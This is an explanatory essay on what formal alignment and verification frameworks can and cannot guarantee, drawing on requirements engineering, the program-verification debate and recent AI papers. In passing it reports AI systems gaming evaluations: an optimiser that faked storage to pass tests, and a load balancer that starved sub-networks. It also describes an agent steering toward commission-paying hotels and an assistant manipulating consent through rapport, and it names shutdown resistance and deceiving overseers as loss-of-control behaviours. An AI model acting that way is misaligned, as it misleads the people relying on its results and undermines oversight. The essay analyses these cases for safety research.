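# What Formal Alignment Frameworks Can and Cannot Guarantee

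## What a formal alignment framework proves, and about what

A formal alignment framework is a set of definitions, assumptions and theorems about a mathematical model of an AI system and its surroundings. Researchers build these frameworks because they want to prove, rather than rely on tests alone, that a system is safe or that it is "corrigible", meaning that it will let people correct it and switch it off. Even a correct theorem is only about the mathematical model. Applying it to the deployed system (the actual software, hardware and trained model, with its users and surroundings) requires further premises, which someone has to check by means other than proof.

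### What it would mean to solve alignment

The alignment problem is, roughly, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, including systems so capable that people could not easily stop them. Whether a theorem could solve it depends on what counts as a solution. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith builds his definition from two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet. He has in mind behaviour like resisting shutdown, misrepresenting their motives and manipulating their training. Benefits means gaining access to the main good things superintelligent AI could do, where "superintelligent" means vastly better than human experts at nearly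 every cognitive task. This goal requires only access, so people who could have used such a system to cure cancer but chose not to would still have achieved it.

On this definition, people solve the problem if they achieve both Safety and Benefits, build superintelligent agents, and can safely elicit those agents' main useful capabilities. Avoiding or handling the problem also counts as not failing. People avoid it if they never build superintelligent agents. They handle it if they build them and keep control, but can safely use them only for a narrow set of tasks (such as mathematical research) or under extreme restrictions. In either case, they could still get the benefits by another route, such as narrower AI or enhanced human cognition. Carlsmith calls Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure" and would accept it if necessary.

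Even Carlsmith's full sense of "solve" is weaker than a phrase like "provably aligned" might suggest. It does not require that people could also build the most capable AI possible and keep it safe, or that developers using safe methods could compete with the most reckless developer. Nor does it require lasting security, or even security for the next few decades. One developer could solve the problem in this sense even if another had already lost control of its AI. And the AI need not share all the values people would endorse after ideal reflection, a standard Carlsmith calls "complete alignment". A theorem could help with any one of these targets and be useless for the others. For example, a proof that some agent will always accept shutdown would help with handling the problem but would contribute very little to complete alignment.

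For Carlsmith, whether an AI has gone rogue depends on what its designers intended. He grants that this can be unclear, as when a developer's written rules, read literally, imply that the AI should lie in a situation the developer never thought about, but he thinks the flagrant cases are clear enough for his purposes. A researcher who wants to prove something still has to replace "intended" with a mathematical condition.

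### The parts of a guarantee

Software engineers ran into this difficulty well before AI researchers did. In the 1990s, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed a framework for requirements engineering, the study of what a system is for and how to write that down. The framework reached its mature form in their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". In *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, Zave summarizes their claim that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing" that matters.

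A requirement is a statement about the world that people want to be true, such as "no one is harmed". Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the example of a lift. The customer wants the car to come to the right floor, but the computer that controls the lift cannot directly sense or change the car's position. It can switch a motor and read some sensors. Jackson uses the term "shared phenomena" for events and states like these, which belong to both the machine and its environment. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must do. In Jackson's strict usage, it refers only to shared phenomena, so that a programmer can satisfy it without knowing anything else about lifts.

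A world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, connects the two. In Jackson's lift example, the sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inch above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor switches off. If the machine switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on, the rising car stops 0.25 inch below the floor.

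The sensor range and the stopping distance are assumptions. The stopping position is a theorem because it follows from those assumptions by logic and arithmetic alone. If the brake wears and the car travels 10 inches instead of 8, it will stop 1.75 inches too high, even though every step of the calculation is correct.

Work on AI uses "specification" more broadly than Jackson does, to mean a precise statement, in the model's terms, of what the system must do. Those terms can include modelled people and modelled harms as well as the system's inputs and outputs. "The car stops within a quarter inch of the floor" would count. A conditional guarantee is a proved statement of the form "if these assumptions hold, the system satisfies this specification". The requirement, that passengers arrive at their floor and don't trip on the way out, is still a statement about the building.

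Zave and Jackson's relation puts the pieces in one line. Write W for the assumptions about the environment (Jackson's own letter is E), S for the specification and R for the requirement:

W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from W and S together, with no further knowledge of the environment. Jackson insists that this is an entailment, not an implication. Merely asserting "W and S imply R" would add another claim about the environment, and the purpose is to list every such claim in W, where someone can check whether it is true.

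In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde calls this kind of deduction a satisfaction argument and requires its premises to be consistent with each other. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so an inconsistent W would "prove" any requirement. He also sorts the statements in W by how reliable they are. Some hold by natural law. Others are hypotheses that might fail, such as "handbrakes are never used below temperatures of –50°". The rest are expectations about what people will do, which the machine cannot enforce.

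For some requirements, no suitable specification exists. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. With conventional lift equipment, the machine cannot detect, even indirectly, which passenger pressed the button and which one left, so meeting the requirement would take a change to the lift, not better programming.

### Reverse thrust on a wet runway

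The standard illustration of W, S ⊢ R is an aircraft example of Jackson's, which van Lamsweerde traces to a book Jackson published in 1995 and which Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, sets out step by step. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing, and engaging it in the air is especially dangerous. The control software cannot directly sense that the aircraft is moving on the runway, but it can read sensors that pulse when the wheels turn. So there are four statements:

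- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheel pulses are on.
- W1: the wheel pulses are on if and only if the wheels are turning.
- W2: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

Reverse thrust is available exactly when the pulses are on (S), the pulses are on exactly when the wheels are turning (W1), and the wheels are turning exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway (W2). Together these imply R, that reverse thrust is available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.

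If the aircraft touches down lightly on a wet runway, it may slide on the film of water. It is then moving without its wheels turning, so the pulses are off and the software withholds reverse thrust, as S prescribes. S is true and R is false. The deduction is still valid, but W2 is false, and no amount of testing the software against S would have revealed that.

Something like this happened to Lufthansa flight 2904 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. According to Easterbrook, the flight computer failed to detect the touchdown, the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, killing two people. He counts the failure to detect the touchdown as a major factor among several. Van Lamsweerde writes only that the accident "might have resulted" from the false assumption. The example is therefore safer to use as an illustration of the reasoning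 than as an account of what caused the crash.

Whether the sliding aircraft violates R depends on how R is worded. Easterbrook's version allows reverse thrust "only when" the aircraft is moving on the runway. Read strictly, this forbids reverse thrust in the air but never requires it on the ground, so the sliding aircraft would satisfy it. The aircraft violates R when the wording is "if and only if", as in *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* (Atlee, Berry and colleagues, 2020), written for their students at the University of Waterloo.

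The two halves of R also depend on different halves of W2. Ruling out reverse thrust in the air requires "if the wheels are turning, the aircraft is on the runway". Having it on the ground requires the converse, and water breaks only the converse. Easterbrook gives a case that breaks the other half, in which mice stow away in the wheel compartment and turn the wheels during the flight. A false assumption therefore undermines only the conclusions whose proofs used it, and an engineer has to go back through the proofs to find out which those are.

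### From intention to deployed system

The whole path from what people want to what a machine does looks like this:

```
human intention → requirement → specification → model → implementation → deployed system
```

A theorem in a formal alignment framework proves that the modelled system meets the specification in the modelled world. It doesn't prove that the model matches the real system, that the modelled world matches the real one, or that the specification captures what people want.

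Grounding adequacy is the degree to which the terms of the specification correspond to the things in the world that people care about. It belongs to the links between intention and specification. Zave and Jackson use designations to make this connection. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo glossary taken from their 1997 paper, defines a designation as an informal description of what a basic formal term means. Jackson gives the example of Mother(x, y). Describing it as "x is the mother of y" leaves unclear whether stepmothers and adoptive mothers count, so "x is the genetic mother of y" is better. He does not think any such rule can be perfect. He concludes that a claim that a system meets its requirements can be no more accurate than this mapping from formal terms to the world, however careful the reasoning that follows.

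Jackson's cautionary example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Nobody had written down what "valve shut" meant, and he thinks this made the mistake easy. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of research in the field, still cites Zave and Jackson on the danger of vague or abstract terms.

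A guarantee also depends on the applicability of its assumptions, that is, whether the theorem's premises are true in the setting where people use the system. This can change even when the software does not. Easterbrook describes a door lock that opens to a valid password. The lock is meant to admit only authorised people, which assumes that they remember their passwords and keep them secret. That may be true enough in an office, but in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them, the same lock meets its specification and still lets the wrong people in. Ordinary conditions can cause such failures. Van Lamsweerde's running example is a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver wants to set off, but the air conditioner also raises the engine speed on a hot day.

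Implementation correctness is whether the running system behaves as the mathematical object in the theorem does. It concerns the step from the model to the implementation, and from there to the hardware in use. Jackson's example of a failure here is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose accidents he puts down to relatively straightforward programming errors. (Some philosophers would say that no proof can close this gap for any physical machine, a separate argument.)

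A real failure can belong to more than one link of the chain. Jackson attributes the failure of the Three Mile Island indicator both to a requirement that engineers implemented wrongly and to a missing designation.

### Other names for these questions

Engineers discuss much the same questions as "grounding adequacy", "applicability of assumptions" and "implementation correctness" under the headings of validation, environment assumptions and verification, though they disagree about where the boundaries run. Easterbrook divides the work into four checks, two of verification and two of validation. The verification checks are that the program, on a particular computer, satisfies the specification S, and that S satisfies the requirements R if the assumptions hold. The validation checks are whether the developers found and understood all the relevant requirements, and all the relevant properties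 of the environment. He thinks the verification checks are objective and could in principle be automated, given precise enough statements. Validation remains a matter of judgement, because two people can disagree about what is true of the world.

But *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) teaches the relation W, S ⊢ R as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula", so courses differ on whether this check is verification or validation. Authors also disagree on the line between requirements and specifications. Easterbrook notes that many authors treat the requirements as whatever the specification contains, and that the 1998 IEEE standard on the subject makes no distinction either. Van Lamsweerde's group used to call the same pair "system goals" and "software constraints". An author who describes a system as "verified" may therefore mean only that the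 program matches the specification, or also that R has been deduced from W and S. In Easterbrook's usage, the word never covers whether W is true.

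## The argument that a proof cannot reach the world

Whether W is true is a question about the physical world, and since 1979 several critics have argued that no proof can settle such a question. Their target was program verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A proof relates formal objects, such as axioms, specifications and program texts, to one another.
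2. A running machine is a physical object, and people learn how physical objects behave by observing them.
3. So no proof by itself establishes what a running machine will do.

An engineer can still deduce something about the machine from a proof by adding a premise such as "this chip behaves as its circuit diagram specifies", but that premise needs evidence.

Three well-known versions of the argument find the weak point in different places, so an answer to one may not touch the others. (Andrew Dickson has since made a version of it about AI systems.)

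### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, started from the way mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A published proof is a message to other mathematicians rather than a long chain of formal logic. They read it, put it in their own terms, generalise it and use it, and find many of the mistakes as they do so. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a flaw in the other's. A third group then reached the American result by another route, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

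They argued that proofs about programs don't get this treatment because nobody wants to read them. The verification of even a tiny program can run to dozens of pages of shallow symbol manipulation. They also did not expect small, readable proofs to add up to a proof of a large system, since more than half the code in real systems is user interfaces and error messages, and the specifications change daily or even hourly.

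This version is about belief and has very little to do with physics, so it would apply just as well to a program that nobody ever ran. It also assumes that people have to check the proofs. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply, McCarthy (1989), one of the field's founders, says researchers knew from the beginning that the proofs would be too long and dull to check by hand, and meant computers to do it. The checking program may have bugs too, but McCarthy answers that it is a single program, so people can put a great deal of work into examining it.

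De Millo and colleagues thought there was a "wealth of evidence" against fully automatic verifiers. The tools have done much better than they expected. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (2026) describes practical provers that handle large programs, whose proofs have far too many steps for a human check to be practical or believable. Much of the 1979 complaint is therefore no longer convincing.

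Two parts of the argument still hold. First, somebody has to make the informal step from what people want to a formal program. Second, a programmer whose verifier prints "VERIFIED" still doesn't know how reliable the program is, or what it will do outside its working limits. De Millo and colleagues feared that such a programmer would take out the safeguards. They quoted the designers of Euclid, a language made for verification, who had made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

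### The rising moon

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people assessing the threat didn't believe the warning because the system was new, tensions were not especially high, and Khrushchev was in New York. Smith (1985) tells the story in *The Limits of Correctness*, drawing on a 1972 book that relied on newspaper reports.

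Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued that a proof would not have helped. He drew a diagram with the computer on the left, the world on the right and a model between them. Designers write the program and its specification in the model's terms, so a proof that the program meets its specification concerns only the left side of the diagram. If the designers left the moon out of their model, it would also be missing from the specification and the proof. In Zave and Jackson's terms, they would have deduced R from a false W.

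Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the term "correctness" with "relative consistency", because a correctness proof shows only that two formal descriptions are compatible. He gives the example of a factoring program that must take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification, though the programmer wanted 2 and 7. If the programmer adds that neither A nor B may equal 1, the program can return −1 and −14 and still meet the specification.

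He did think that trying to write such proofs was useful, because people have to spell out their model and often find bugs while doing so. But he also wanted programs tested in their real setting, and warned that simulations are no substitute. A simulated attack is based on the same model, so if the designers forgot to include the moon, the simulation won't include it either.

Smith wrote that there was no theory of the relationship between model and world, and that people have no guarantee their models are right. They can still gather evidence about their models. For example, the designers at Thule could have learned about the moon by running the radar for a month with nobody ready to fire.

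### Fetzer's two kinds of verification

The philosopher James Fetzer gave the most sweeping version of this argument in *Program Verification* (1988), where he argued that the idea of verifying programs rests on an "equivocation". An algorithm is a logical structure that people can prove things about, while a program loaded into a computer is part of a physical process and makes things happen. Proving something about the algorithm and then claiming it of the loaded program is what later writers usually call a category mistake. Fetzer concluded that verification, as a completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform, is "not even a theoretical possibility".

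Fetzer distinguished absolute from relative verification. Absolute verification is conclusive because the result follows by deduction alone, but it applies only to abstract objects. Relative verification applies to physical systems and is inconclusive because it depends on premises that only experience can support. In an online debate, Fetzer (1990) held that proofs give "only relative, inconclusive evidence" of performance rather than an "absolute, conclusive guarantee".

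Fetzer disagreed with De Millo and colleagues about what a proof is, holding that a formal proof does not need an audience. Barwise (1989) writes in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that Fetzer thought they had mistaken the "proof sketches" in mathematics journals for formal proofs.

Two failures in American early-warning systems show how Fetzer's argument differs from Smith's. The computer at Thule could have carried out every instruction perfectly and still reported the moon as missiles, and Smith's argument concerns this kind of failure. Fetzer's argument concerns failures that a perfect model of the sky would not have prevented. Smith reports one at another American warning system, where a faulty chip put random digits into the count of Soviet missiles.

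The claim that nobody can verify a physical program is false if taken literally. In *Fetzer*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) points out that a specification can be logically equivalent to "true". Every program satisfies such a specification, even one running on real hardware, and the proof takes a single step. But it rules nothing out, so the guarantee is worthless. Fetzer's claim still holds for any specification that the machine could violate by malfunctioning.

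### Had anyone promised more?

Ten researchers, including several leading figures in verification, wrote to the journal that had published Fetzer's article. In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989) accused him of attacking a "straw man". They said that he had cited nobody who claimed "conclusive absolute verification" as a goal, and that many technical papers carefully described the limits of verification. Fetzer replied on the same pages that work he had cited by Hoare and Dijkstra contained the idea, if not the phrase.

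Both sides had a point. C. A. R. Hoare, another founder of the field, had written in 1969 that programming is "an exact science", because people can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of running it. McCarthy (1985), in *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs*, called it "a mathematical disgrace" that people debug programs at all. In his 1989 draft the goal is still to eliminate tests on individual cases, but he also lists five things that can go wrong with a verified program: the machine may fail, the manual may misdescribe the machine, the compiler or the proof checker may be faulty, and the specification may not be what the customer wanted.

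Hoare was more careful than the short quotations suggest. The mathematician Richard Dudley complained that Barwise had dropped the words "in any given environment" when he quoted Hoare's sentence about an exact science. Dudley also noted that Fetzer had quoted Hoare's declaration that computers are mathematical machines but not his next admission, that "all the actual evidence is against" it. Barwise replied that "environment" might mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them, so the missing words would not have settled what Hoare meant.

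By 1990 the two sides agreed more than their tone suggested. Fetzer protested that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, and McCarthy described it the same way. McCarthy gave the example of a program that directs aircraft landing at an airport. Whether the program gives the right instructions for its inputs is a purely mathematical question, but safe landings also depend on the sensors, the radio, the pilots' obedience and the absence of aircraft outside the system. People can prove that the landings will be safe too, but only within a theory of how pilots and aircraft behave.

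### What applied mathematics can support

Barwise reports a reply to Fetzer from three verification researchers, Bevier, Smith (a different Smith) and Young. They argued that if verification is applied mathematics, the gap between its proofs and the world is the same one every engineer works with. They granted that a physical AND gate, a basic part of a computer chip, does not always behave like the mathematical function it stands for. But they thought the difference was small enough not to matter, and that anyone who denied all connection between the two would have to give up physics as well.

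De Millo and colleagues had already used bridges and aircraft to argue against verification. They wrote that nobody can deduce that a bridge will stand, and that people trust the equations for stress because they see bridges standing. They concluded that programmers should aim for reliability and forget about perfection. Barwise uses the same kind of comparison to conclude that there is nothing specially wrong with proofs about software. The two conclusions are compatible, because a proof can be one reason among several to think a program reliable.

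Barwise defends approximate axioms by arguing that, if the world is "continuous enough", nearly true premises lead to nearly true conclusions. This defence applies less well to software than to bridges because programs are often not continuous. De Millo and colleagues stressed that changing a single bit can wreck a program. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it, a fault that no ordinary test drive would reveal.

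This makes proof more valuable, but it also makes false assumptions more dangerous. Tests reveal little about inputs nobody tried. Writing in *Fetzer*, on the same mailing list as Ladkin, Thomas (2019) notes that a proof can rule out overflow (numbers growing too large for the space allotted) for every combination of inputs, which no feasible amount of testing could do. However, a slightly wrong premise may lead to a badly wrong conclusion.

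The argument establishes that every informative guarantee about a deployed system has an empirical part, but not that this part must be weak. Its strength depends on the evidence for each premise, which can vary widely within one system. Barwise thought that models of programs and computers were better than most models in applied mathematics, because people understand how these machines work. He was much more pessimistic about modelling users and surroundings, and wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling what a user believes and wants.

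Paulson reports similar experience from later projects. He asked a colleague, Gerwin Klein, what is left to test in seL4, an operating-system kernel that Paulson describes as fully verified in all its functions. Klein's list includes code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations the proof doesn't cover, timing, and whether the interface is what people intended. Paulson also mentions a study of a verified compiler, CompCert, in which researchers found bugs only in the unverified parts. He concludes that bugs do not seem to turn up in verified code. Two projects are limited evidence, and Paulson is defending his own field, but they are examples of a strong empirical part.

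*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) openly separates what it proves from what must be trusted. It describes a system in which, before each action, an AI agent must supply a proof that the action keeps to an agreed contract. A separate program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. The paper proves that the contract's constraints hold even if the agent is malicious. The people involved still have to trust the checker, the software around it and the descriptions of what each tool does, and the framework makes someone responsible for each of these assumptions.

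In one example, a travel agency's agent may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Both parties agree in advance on an AI model to produce the ratings from photos and reviews. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the checker refuses because the hotel has no qualifying rating. The proof ensures that the recorded rating is high enough, but not that the model rated the hotel accurately.

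## Whether the formal terms mean what matters

A hotel's recorded rating protects a family only if it is related to whether the hotel suits them. Grounding adequacy is the match between a specification's terms, such as this rating, and what people care about. The match depends on both the term and what it is used for. A rating based on photos and reviews may be a good guide to cleanliness but a poor one to noise.

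Grounding adequacy concerns whether the meaning people have given a formal term is the right one. It differs from the similarly named "symbol grounding problem", which concerns how a token such as *cat* can be about cats at all. Engineers can judge whether a lift controller's "car at floor" signal corresponds to the car being at the floor, even though the controller understands nothing.

Poor grounding also differs from a false assumption. On the wet runway, "moving on the runway" meant what the engineers wanted it to mean, but they wrongly assumed that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving there. Coding errors are a third kind of problem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accept a tiny bogus proof of the theorem. A rough test is to suppose that every assumption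 is true and all the code is correct. If the system meets its specification and people still don't get what they wanted, the terms are poorly grounded.

The test is inconclusive when a contract defines its own terms. In Proof-Carrying Contracts, the framework behind the hotel example, an AI model rates the hotels as the appointed "expert", and its verdict "counts as the truth". Suppose the expert gives 8 out of 10 to a hotel where noise from an all-night building site keeps the family awake. If the clause means "the hotel suits the family", the contract depends on the false assumption that the expert is accurate. If it means "the appointed expert rated the hotel at least 7", every assumption may be true and the code may be perfect, and the problem is what the parties chose "rating" to mean. Such a definition can be a sensible way to settle who gets paid, but it doesn't ensure that the hotel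 suits the family.

### Two thousand euros

The budget clause in the same contract looks easier, since people can count euros. A family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange three nights and a visa, and the agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. The formal clause is x.spent ≤ 2000, where x.spent is a number in the task records. Before each booking, the agent must prove that the inequality will still hold.

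Suppose the agent books three nights at 900, 600 and 480 euros. The record shows 1,980 euros and every proof is valid. If the booking service also charges a 30-euro fee that isn't recorded, the family has spent 2,010 euros.

Ciliberto and colleagues therefore separate compliance, a property of the recorded state s, from safety, a property of the world w. They write C(s) when the record keeps to the contract and Safe(w) when the world is as the parties want it. A relation ρ(w, s) connects the two and holds when s is a valid description of w. Getting from compliance to safety takes two further conditions:

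- Fidelity: the record is a valid description of the world when the contract starts, and remains one while each operation runs.
- Adequacy: if ρ(w, s) and C(s) both hold, then Safe(w) holds.

Their theorem on world safety then has a short proof. An earlier theorem gives C(s) at every instant while the contract runs, fidelity gives ρ(w, s), and adequacy then gives Safe(w). The proof has the same form as Zave and Jackson's deduction of R from W and S, with the link between record and world stated as a premise.

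Whether the missing fee violates fidelity or adequacy depends on what "spent" means. If "spent" means an upper limit on everything the service charges, the record stopped being valid when the service added the fee, so fidelity failed. If it means the total of the advertised prices, the record was valid throughout, but adequacy failed, because advertised prices below 2,000 euros don't imply charges below 2,000 euros.

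The travel contract uses the first meaning, since each booking amount is supposed to cap the charges, including fees. Adequacy then follows by arithmetic, because the actual charges are at most the recorded amount, which is at most 2,000 euros. The record need not be exact, so an entry of 900 euros is valid for a room that costs 870. But someone still has to check whether the service keeps charges within the recorded amount.

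Giving a record a more cautious meaning can make it easier to keep valid but less useful. If a hotel cancels a booking on Wednesday, "the service reported a confirmed booking on Tuesday" stays true, but the traveller cares about "the booking is confirmed", which is now false.

Ciliberto and colleagues point out that even after proving adequacy, the parties must establish that Safe expresses the protection they intended. If the family's real worry was going overdrawn, a 1,900-euro trip that had to be paid for before payday could satisfy Safe and still overdraw their account. Grounding adequacy also covers whether Safe expresses the intended protection, so it is broader than what Ciliberto and colleagues call adequacy.

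### The requirement gap and the model gap

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, make a similar division for software written by AI agents. An agent revises a program until an evaluator, such as a test suite or a proof checker, accepts it. The evaluator judges the program against stated requirements, under a model of the environment where the program will run. (These "requirements" are written statements, so they are closer to what the previous sections called a specification.)

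A sound proof closes what Krentsel and colleagues call the evaluation gap, in which the evaluator accepts a program that violates the stated requirements in the modelled environment, usually because the tests missed a case. It does not close the requirement gap or the model gap. The requirement gap is the difference between what the people responsible for the software intend and what the stated requirements contain. The model gap is the difference between the modelled environment and the real one.

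Their main example has both gaps. An AI optimiser had to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves any value a client supplies and returns it on request. The reported throughput rose to about six times the original, and the new program passed every correctness test. But it no longer stored the values. Because the benchmark's values were predictable, the program kept a single seed and regenerated them when asked. The requirements did not include preserving arbitrary values, which is a requirement gap. Real clients' values, unlike the benchmark's, are not predictable, which is a model gap. A more realistic benchmark would narrow the model gap but would not add the missing requirement.

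In another of their cases, the model of the environment was correct and only the requirements were at fault. An optimiser had to balance the load among the sub-networks of a large AI model, and it improved its score by sending some of them no work. The objective omitted the condition that every sub-network should do some of the work.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify either gap as closed. For the requirement gap, they give several reasons:

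- People know more about what they want than they write down. Few would think to state that a store must store things, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they didn't either.
- People find out what they want by watching the system. A manager may see the need for human approval only after an agent has paid out its first four-figure refund.
- A program trained to predict people's judgements could match every past judgement and still get the next one wrong.

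These reasons are persuasive but don't prove impossibility, and Krentsel and colleagues allow exceptions. For example, an adder might receive two 8-bit numbers x and y and be required to output (x + y) mod 256. This requirement is exact for all 65,536 possible input pairs, and both gaps can be closed for this property. Timing, power consumption and behaviour at high temperatures would each need further requirements and a larger model.

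They also treat mathematics as exceptional. A theorem is about a formal system, so the model has no separate physical environment to misrepresent. But a formal statement can still differ from the question a mathematician meant to ask.

### A valid proof of a different problem

This happened with Erdős problem 124, a question left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On 30 November, Nguyễn (2025) wrote in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a post on the Lean community's forum, that Harmonic's theorem-proving system, Aristotle, had proved it in Lean "all by itself". Within the hour, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that, "before everyone goes crazy", someone who cared about Erdős problems should confirm that the formal statement was correct.

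His caution was justified. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Without that hypothesis, the statement follows from Brown's criterion, a known result. Aristotle had proved this easier version within hours. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that the version Aristotle proved was not the harder problem Erdős intended.

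In this case the error was already present in ordinary mathematical prose, before anyone wrote the problem in Lean. Comparing the formal statement with those two papers would not have exposed it. Somebody had to know what Erdős was really asking. (The proof was still useful, because nobody had noticed that the published version was easy.)

Errors can also enter during translation into formal language. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) evaluated Aristotle on 823 problems from a classic collection by Pólya and Szegő. Lean accepted the system's proofs for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the problem asked, so at least 30% of the problems received a valid proof of a different theorem. The evaluation is self-published and covers a single system, so the exact percentage may not apply to others.

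Mathematical statements should be among the easier things to formalize correctly, because they are usually short, experts can read them, and people rarely disagree about what terms like "prime number" mean. A specification of "harm" is likely to be harder to get right because it has none of these advantages.

### Can anyone specify harm completely?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification can capture harm completely. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. Let O be the true classification of situations into harmful and harmless, and let I be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) is the average uncertainty, measured in bits, about whether a situation is harmful. The mutual information I(O; I) is how much of that uncertainty goes away once someone knows the specification. Young's theorem is that

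I(O; I) < H(O)

for every specification, provided that the truth about harm is external to it. The proof sketch has two premises:

1. O is external to the specification, so it contains information that is not in I.
2. Capturing O perfectly would require I(O; I) = H(O), which means that I fully determines O.

The second premise is correct, but the first doesn't follow from O being external. Suppose a fair coin lands heads and someone in the next room writes "heads" in a notebook. The coin is external to the notebook, its entropy is one bit, and the notebook contains that whole bit. In general I(O; I) is at most H(O), and the two are equal whenever the specification settles every case. The theorem was meant to answer whether a specification of harm could ever settle every case. Young grants that the assumptions about formal systems and external reference could be challenged.

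Young also makes a conjecture about ambiguous terms such as "harm", which can mean physical injury, emotional distress or economic damage. People and cultures give these meanings different weights. Young measures the spread of meanings by its entropy and conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment if this entropy is above zero. The supporting argument infers an unavoidable gap from positive entropy, but the coin is again a counterexample. It is still plausible that, if people disagree about what counts as harm, no single text will match all of their views. Young compares the limit to the halting problem, the best-known undecidability result, but the central argument doesn't use undecidability.

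Even if the inequality were true of every specification of harm, a conservative specification could still be safe. Suppose 10 of 100 equally likely situations are harmful. Rule A permits 50 situations, all harmless. Rule B permits 91, one of them harmful. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of alignment, where higher is better. The ratio is about 0.23 for rule A and 0.83 for rule B, although only rule A prevents all the harm. The ratio measures how well a rule separates harmful situations from harmless ones, but to guarantee safety, a rule only has to never permit a harmful one.

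The drawback is that rule A also forbids 40 harmless situations, and someone must still establish that the 50 it permits are harmless. Caution also helps only when a harmless option exists. In Young's own example, a medical system must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries, and refusing to choose would harm all six.

The other option is to specify less. The theorem is about complete specifications of harm, so it doesn't apply to a spending limit or an adder. Young suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones. How much such partial specifications can cover also matters for Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme to prove that AI systems meet safety specifications.

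### When the specification stays fixed

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, gives a philosophical argument against relying on any fixed specification of human values. It has three premises:

1. The is–ought gap: facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose, so data about behaviour cannot fix the content of values.
2. Value pluralism: values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, as Isaiah Berlin argued, so no single utility function can represent them all.
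3. The extended frame problem: an AI system's own operation creates situations that its designers didn't foresee, and a fixed statement of values will misfit them.

Spizzirri concludes that a fixed specification is not enough for "robust alignment", in which a system keeps the same commitments when it gains new capabilities or meets new situations. Partial remedies exist for each problem, but they interfere with one another. For example, designers can respond to pluralism by keeping several objectives instead of one, but they must then decide how much each matters, which they cannot learn from behavioural data. The objectives may also change meaning once the system is in use. Spizzirri says the trap arises at "closure", when a specification stops updating from the process it governs.

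One of Spizzirri's examples is an assistant that must get consent before taking important actions. When the designers write the rule, consent means explicit approval. Later the assistant becomes part of people's lives and builds such rapport that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. It still meets the specification, but explicit approval no longer shows that the choice was free of manipulation.

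Spizzirri concedes that the paper does not prove that every fixed approach must fail, only that the known remedies undermine one another. Spizzirri also accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for "tool systems", meaning bounded, task-specific systems that people monitor from outside. So Spizzirri largely grants that a domain-limited specification can escape the problem. The travel contract, for instance, expires after 30 days, and "2,000 euros" is unlikely to change its meaning in that time.

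Conservative specifications handle some of the premises better than others. The is–ought gap is little threat to a family that decides on a budget, because the family supplies the value judgement instead of deriving it from data. Pluralism is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank every outcome, but a safety specification only has to separate the permitted from the forbidden. It can forbid whatever any of several conflicting values condemns, as long as this leaves something permitted. Spizzirri objects that the system must eventually pick one action, and that if it picks arbitrarily, it can't be called aligned. This is a fair objection to a claim of complete alignment, but a claim of safety only requires that the action be permitted.

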